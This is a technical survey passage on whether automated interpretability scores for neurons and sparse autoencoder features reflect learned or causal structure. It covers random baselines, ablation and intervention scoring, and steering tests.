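Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and fixed only part of the SAE at random values. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions used to rebuild the input. They tried three restrictions:

- a frozen decoder, with random directions that never change
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values
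- a frozen encoder, with random weights, so that training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder

The main experiments used the model Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 in automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and explained nearly as much of the variance in the activations (0.79 compared with 0.85). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on such metrics do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

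The interpretability figures come from a single run, so the gap of 0.03 may be noise, and the true difference could go either way. The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Explanation scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and both decoder restrictions leave the encoder free to learn. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting one.

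The frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three for explanation scores, because the direction each feature responds to is random. But the features are still computed from the activations of a trained language model, which may already group similar text together. The researchers also sometimes drew the random directions to match the covariance of those activations, which favors directions along which real text varies. This could help explain why a partly random SAE did well here while Paulo and colleagues' fully random one did not. The two studies used different models, features and tests, so 0.87 and 0.55 are not directly comparable.

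### Random language models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on three random versions of each model. The first version is the model before training. The other two have new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. One of these randomizes the whole model, and the other keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.

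Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions largely overlapped, and the detection results were similar. The gap was wider for the smallest models, where the random versions scored lower. SAEs trained on ten times as much text gave qualitatively similar results for the two model sizes tested.

Scores fell to near chance in a control where the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that "small" no longer had a consistent representation. The other random models preserve this consistency because a given token always starts from the same vector, even if that vector was not learned in training.

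A short derivation shows how the structure can survive random weights. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Σ zⱼdⱼ, in which most of the coefficients zⱼ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = Σ zⱼ(Wdⱼ)

The multiplication changes the directions but not the coefficients or their sparsity, so an SAE can still look for the same sparse causes afterward. Toy experiments suggest that random networks with nonlinear layers may even make their inputs sparser, but the researchers do not settle which effect matters more in language models.

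The resulting features tend to be simple. In a model with entirely random weights, one was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which share a string of letters but no meaning. To measure this simplicity, the researchers used the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one divided equally among four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it stayed lower, and features spread over many tokens tended to have poor explanation scores. Only the trained models also had features with both high entropy and high scores. Looking at the two numbers together therefore separates trained from random models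 better than the average score does.

The paper cites Anthropic's 2023 experiment on a one-layer model as a contrary result, because scores there did distinguish trained from random weights. They did so only for features not tied to a single token.

The paper also discusses contrary evidence from chess, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. The researchers suggest that language is a special case because its concepts are rare and this sparsity corresponds to meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the same way.

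A random network still transforms its input, so "the token 'Stark'" can be an accurate explanation of one of its features, and a high score for that explanation is correct. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned unless the same pipeline is also run on a random version of that model for comparison. The researchers do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

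## Does a high score show what a neuron or feature does inside the model?

Simulation, detection and fuzzing test when a neuron or feature is active, not what its activity causes. Later layers use its activation to predict the next token. An explanation such as "days of the week" can correctly describe what makes a neuron active without describing how the model uses that activation.

Testing on more text wouldn't close this gap. Suppose two models have identical layers up to the tenth and different ones after that. A feature in the tenth layer is active on exactly the same tokens in both, so any explanation of it gets the same scores. The later layers may rely heavily on the feature in one model and ignore it in the other. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes a similar argument about correlations, rank tests and other statistics that researchers compute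 from activations to find the features behind a behavior. To a first approximation, the effect of a small change Δ(h) to the activations h is the average, over prompts, of

Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

where F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and the gradient ∇F(h) is the rate at which F changes with each activation. The gradient depends on the later layers, so no statistic of the recorded activations can supply it.

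### OpenAI's ablation score

Bills and colleagues did have a test that involves the model's output. In ablation scoring, they ran the subject model with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulator's predictions, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. For comparison, they replaced the activations with the neuron's mean, μ, at every token. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

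ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

Here m(x) is the model's next-token probabilities on text x, m(x, n = s(x)) is those probabilities when simulated activations replace the real ones in neuron n, and E is the average over texts. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. It is averaged over the tokens of each text. If replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones causes an average divergence of 0.002, and replacing them with their mean causes 0.010, the score is 0.8. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the mean scores 0.

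According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI mostly used correlation because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and it found correlation to be a reasonable proxy. Correlation can be computed from activations the pipeline has already recorded, but ablation scoring requires running the subject model again for every neuron.

A short derivation shows why the two should roughly agree. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change in activation. If we ignore interactions between tokens, the ablation score is then approximately

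1 − Σ cᵢ(sᵢ − tᵢ)² / Σ cᵢ(tᵢ − μ)²

where tᵢ and sᵢ are the true and simulated activations at token i, and cᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to the neuron at that token. If every cᵢ is the same, this is R², which equals the squared correlation once the predictions have the best possible scale.

The correlation and ablation scores diverge when the output is more sensitive at some tokens than at others. In the earlier "next Friday" example, the explanation "days of the week" misses a weak activation at "noon" and has a correlation of 0.97. With calibrated predictions and equal sensitivities, its ablation score would be about 0.94. If the output were ten times as sensitive at "noon" as elsewhere, the ablation score would drop to about 0.52.

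Ablation scoring weights each wrong prediction by how much it changes the model's output, but it doesn't test whether the explanation describes the neuron's effect. If "days of the week" predicted every activation perfectly, it would score 1 whether the neuron made "morning" or "meeting" more likely as the next word.

### Testing OpenAI's best explanations

In September 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported two further tests of OpenAI's explanations. The first test is observational and uses the strict "all and only" reading. The researchers counted about 1,700 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total, and randomly sampled 300 of them.

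To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and write a sentence containing each one. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

On average, the explanations had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. The neurons were inactive on about a third of the text that fit their explanations, and the explanations covered only half of the strings that activated the neurons. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so OpenAI's explanations did contain information about their neurons. But they described the neurons much less fully than simulation scores above 0.8 had suggested.

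Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of only 0.1 with the simulation score. The simulation scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow tends to weaken a correlation. The result shows that simulation scores are of little use for ranking the highest-scoring neurons, but not that they are uninformative across all neurons.

### Swapping activations

The second test asks whether a neuron carries the concept to the model's output. It uses an interchange intervention, in which the model processes one input while a neuron keeps the value it had on another. Take a neuron whose explanation is "years":

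1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the recorded value.
3. Check the next token. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the swap has had no effect.

The researchers chose six common concepts, which covered about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of OpenAI's set. They tested each concept with two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do perfectly, using 256 pairs of inputs per task.

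| Concept | Share of explanations | Example of a task | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles ( | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also | played |
| Locations | 4% | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa |
| Names of people | 1% | Alice didn't come because | she |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is | Thursday |
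| Plurals | 0.1% | We saw the trees, which | were |

The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as the explanation predicted. They also swapped groups made up of the few percent of a layer's neurons that OpenAI's method had linked most confidently to the concept. On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons. The groups linked to numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than groups the researchers had selected by correlating activations directly with the concept's tokens.

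The single-neuron result is weaker evidence than it looks. Both inputs in a pair contain an example of the concept, such as a year, so a neuron that was equally active on every year would have the same value in both, and swapping the values would change nothing. That neuron would fail the test even if "years" described it perfectly and the model relied on it. A neuron can pass only if its activation differs between years, but the explanation claims only that it responds to years. A model may also spread a concept over many neurons, so that changing one of them has too little effect to alter the answer.

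The group results are harder to dismiss because groups selected by correlation did change the answers, which shows that the tasks could detect an effect. Groups selected by explanation mostly did not change the answers in the same test.

### Vague words or unsuitable neurons?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* considers two causes of these failures, one of which is the wording of the explanations. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not cover pasta. The explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark. The researchers suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a programming language than in English.

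The other possible cause is that single neurons are the wrong units to explain. Both causes seem to matter, but for different errors. Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. They are usually less vague than explanations about meaning, which may account for some of the difference. Vagueness can't account for all the errors, because the researchers had already removed ambiguous sentences from the test.

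Low recall comes mostly from the neurons themselves. In most of the errors the researchers examined, the neuron was also active on a second, unrelated concept, as polysemanticity would predict. A more precise description of the first concept would not cover the second. In at least six of 100 cases, the neuron also responded to the opposite of the explained concept, such as "above" when the explanation was about "below".

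Some errors occurred because the explainer missed a pattern it could have described. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and was often inactive on days that didn't follow "on". Mentioning "on" in the explanation would probably have improved both precision and recall.

An experiment with groups of neurons is further evidence against using single neurons as the unit of explanation. The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether a concept was present from a weighted sum of neuron activations. The probes reached an F1 of 0.73 with 16 neurons selected by their explanations and 0.69 with 16 random neurons. Information about a concept is evidently spread across so many neurons that the explanations barely help locate it. Researchers usually turn to SAE features instead, but the effects of these features aren't necessarily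 clearer, even when their activation patterns are.

### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. One word is enough to describe this effect, but the text that activates the feature has no simple description, and the feature's detection score was 0.6. The feature tends to be active where the next word is likely to concern reputation. Text about a scandal, a restaurant review or a job reference could all lead up to such a word, so an explanation of the inputs has to describe how the model anticipates it.

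They call this an output feature, meaning one that causes an easily described property of the model's output. To score explanations of such effects, they introduced intervention scoring. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation increased, and a scorer then computes how probable the explanation is after reading each continuation. In simplified notation, the score is

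S = E[log p(z | changed text)] − E[log p(z | normal text)]

where z is the explanation. If the explanation "reputation" has a log-probability of −9 after the normal text and −6 after the changed text, the difference is 3, which means the intervention has made the explanation about 20 times as probable.

The comparison is only fair if the interventions are equally strong. Increasing a feature enough can make the model repeat the same few words whatever the prompt, and such an effect is trivially easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore measure strength by the KL divergence (another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the normal and changed next-token probabilities:

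σ = E[KL(p(· | x) ‖ p_I(· | x))]

Here p and p_I are the model's probabilities without and with the intervention. For each feature, the size of the increase was adjusted until σ was within about 10% of a chosen value.

The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, read ten prompts and the tokens whose probabilities had risen most. The researchers scored its explanation on 30 other prompts, with continuations of up to eight tokens. Trained SAE features scored higher than those of a random SAE, and the explanations scored higher than explanations shuffled between features. Scores were also higher in later layers, whose features have a more direct effect on the output.

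The researchers found a slight negative correlation between a feature's intervention score and its fuzzing score in layer 32, but little correlation in the early layers or in layer 41. In layer 32, features with poor descriptions of their inputs had effects that were, on average, slightly easier to describe. The two scores belong to different explanations, one written from activating text and the other from changes in output. The researchers didn't test the first kind of explanation on effects, so the correlation doesn't show that explanations with high fuzzing scores are bad at predicting effects.

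### Testing the same explanation both ways

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tested each explanation on both inputs and outputs. The input test, a variant of generation scoring, uses five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The explanation passes if the first five produce a higher average activation.

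The output test steers a feature by setting it to a high value while the subject model generates text. The model writes 12 short texts this way for the feature being tested and 12 for each of two randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini reads the explanation and picks the set of texts that matches it. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The study covered about 12,000 neurons and SAE features in four models, and compared three ways of writing explanations:

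- **MaxAct** describes the text that activates the feature most strongly, as most pipelines do.
- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into token scores. The explainer reads the 50 tokens that this promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most.
- **TokenChange** steers the feature on 32 random passages and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

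MaxAct generally did better on the input test, while VocabProj and TokenChange did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Explanations based on all three methods did better on both tests than those based on any one, with one exception.

That exception is the most relevant to simulation scoring. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested Transluce's explanations, which Transluce had selected from many candidates by simulation score. These explanations did best on the input test, but VocabProj and TokenChange beat them on the output test, so selecting for a high simulation score did not yield the best descriptions of the neurons' effects.

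Each method has an advantage partly because its evidence resembles the test. TokenChange gives the explainer the tokens that steering promotes, and the output test then uses text generated by steering. Even so, TokenChange's explanations left many effects undescribed. GPT-4o mini matched them to the right texts about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), and 45–50% of the time for features in feed-forward layers. If it guessed whenever it didn't recognize a match, it recognized only about half of the matches for residual-stream features and a quarter or less for feed-forward features.

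The input and output descriptions of a feature can both be right and still differ. One feature was mainly active on text about competition in business and finance, and steering it promoted the concept of war. Together these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would suggest alone. The researchers compared MaxAct and VocabProj explanations of 100 features, considering explanations that had passed both tests:

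| Relation between the two explanations | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that combine into a fuller account | 23% |
| The output explanation is a more general version of the input one | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Output-based explanations can also cover features that never seem to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such "dead" features in Gemma 2 2B and used their VocabProj and TokenChange results to write prompts. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of those in feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only one ordinary token after the start-of-text marker, which is far from normal text. These results are evidence that the features can activate, but they are little help in understanding what the features do in practice.

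The same idea works for images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a blank image to a model that handles both images and text, steers one visual feature, and has the model's language component describe what it "sees". The method doesn't need a collection of activating images, though the paper also tries combining it with the images that activated each feature most strongly.

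### Recent causal tests

Other recent studies test whether features with interpretable activations also have useful effects. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared the interpretability scores of whole SAEs with how much steering improved when researchers selected the best features. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was −0.069. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair had the larger improvement about 47% of the time, slightly below chance.

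*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had AI agents search for features representing a given concept. When the concept was Portuguese, many of the agents' features clearly separated Portuguese text from other text, but only a few reliably made the model write Portuguese. The features chosen by four of the agents, including those running on Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, did not make it do so on any of six prompts. A feature can therefore detect a concept well without controlling the model's output, although this example covers only one concept.

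These tests need a comparison with random features, because a large change to almost anything inside a model alters its output. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered features at three increasing strengths while a model answered multiple-choice questions. For features the researchers had selected, the effect grew steadily with strength in 51.8% of 8,256 cases. The figure for random active features was 46.6%, so the 51.8% is not good evidence of a causal role on its own.

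A single average can also hide differences between contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering can have different effects on different prompts, sometimes the opposite of what was intended. It proposes measuring how consistent a feature's effects are, since one label may not describe all of them.

An intervention that shows no effect also needs checking, because the test may be at fault. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) studied small SAEs whose true features were known. According to the paper, even a perfect match between a learned direction and a true feature is only correlational. An SAE can learn the right direction and still not activate it when the feature is present. But the paper's first steering test always pushed in the positive direction, and in one model the learned direction pointed the opposite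 way from the true feature. The push drove the output into a range that the model cuts off at zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0 even though the feature did have an effect.
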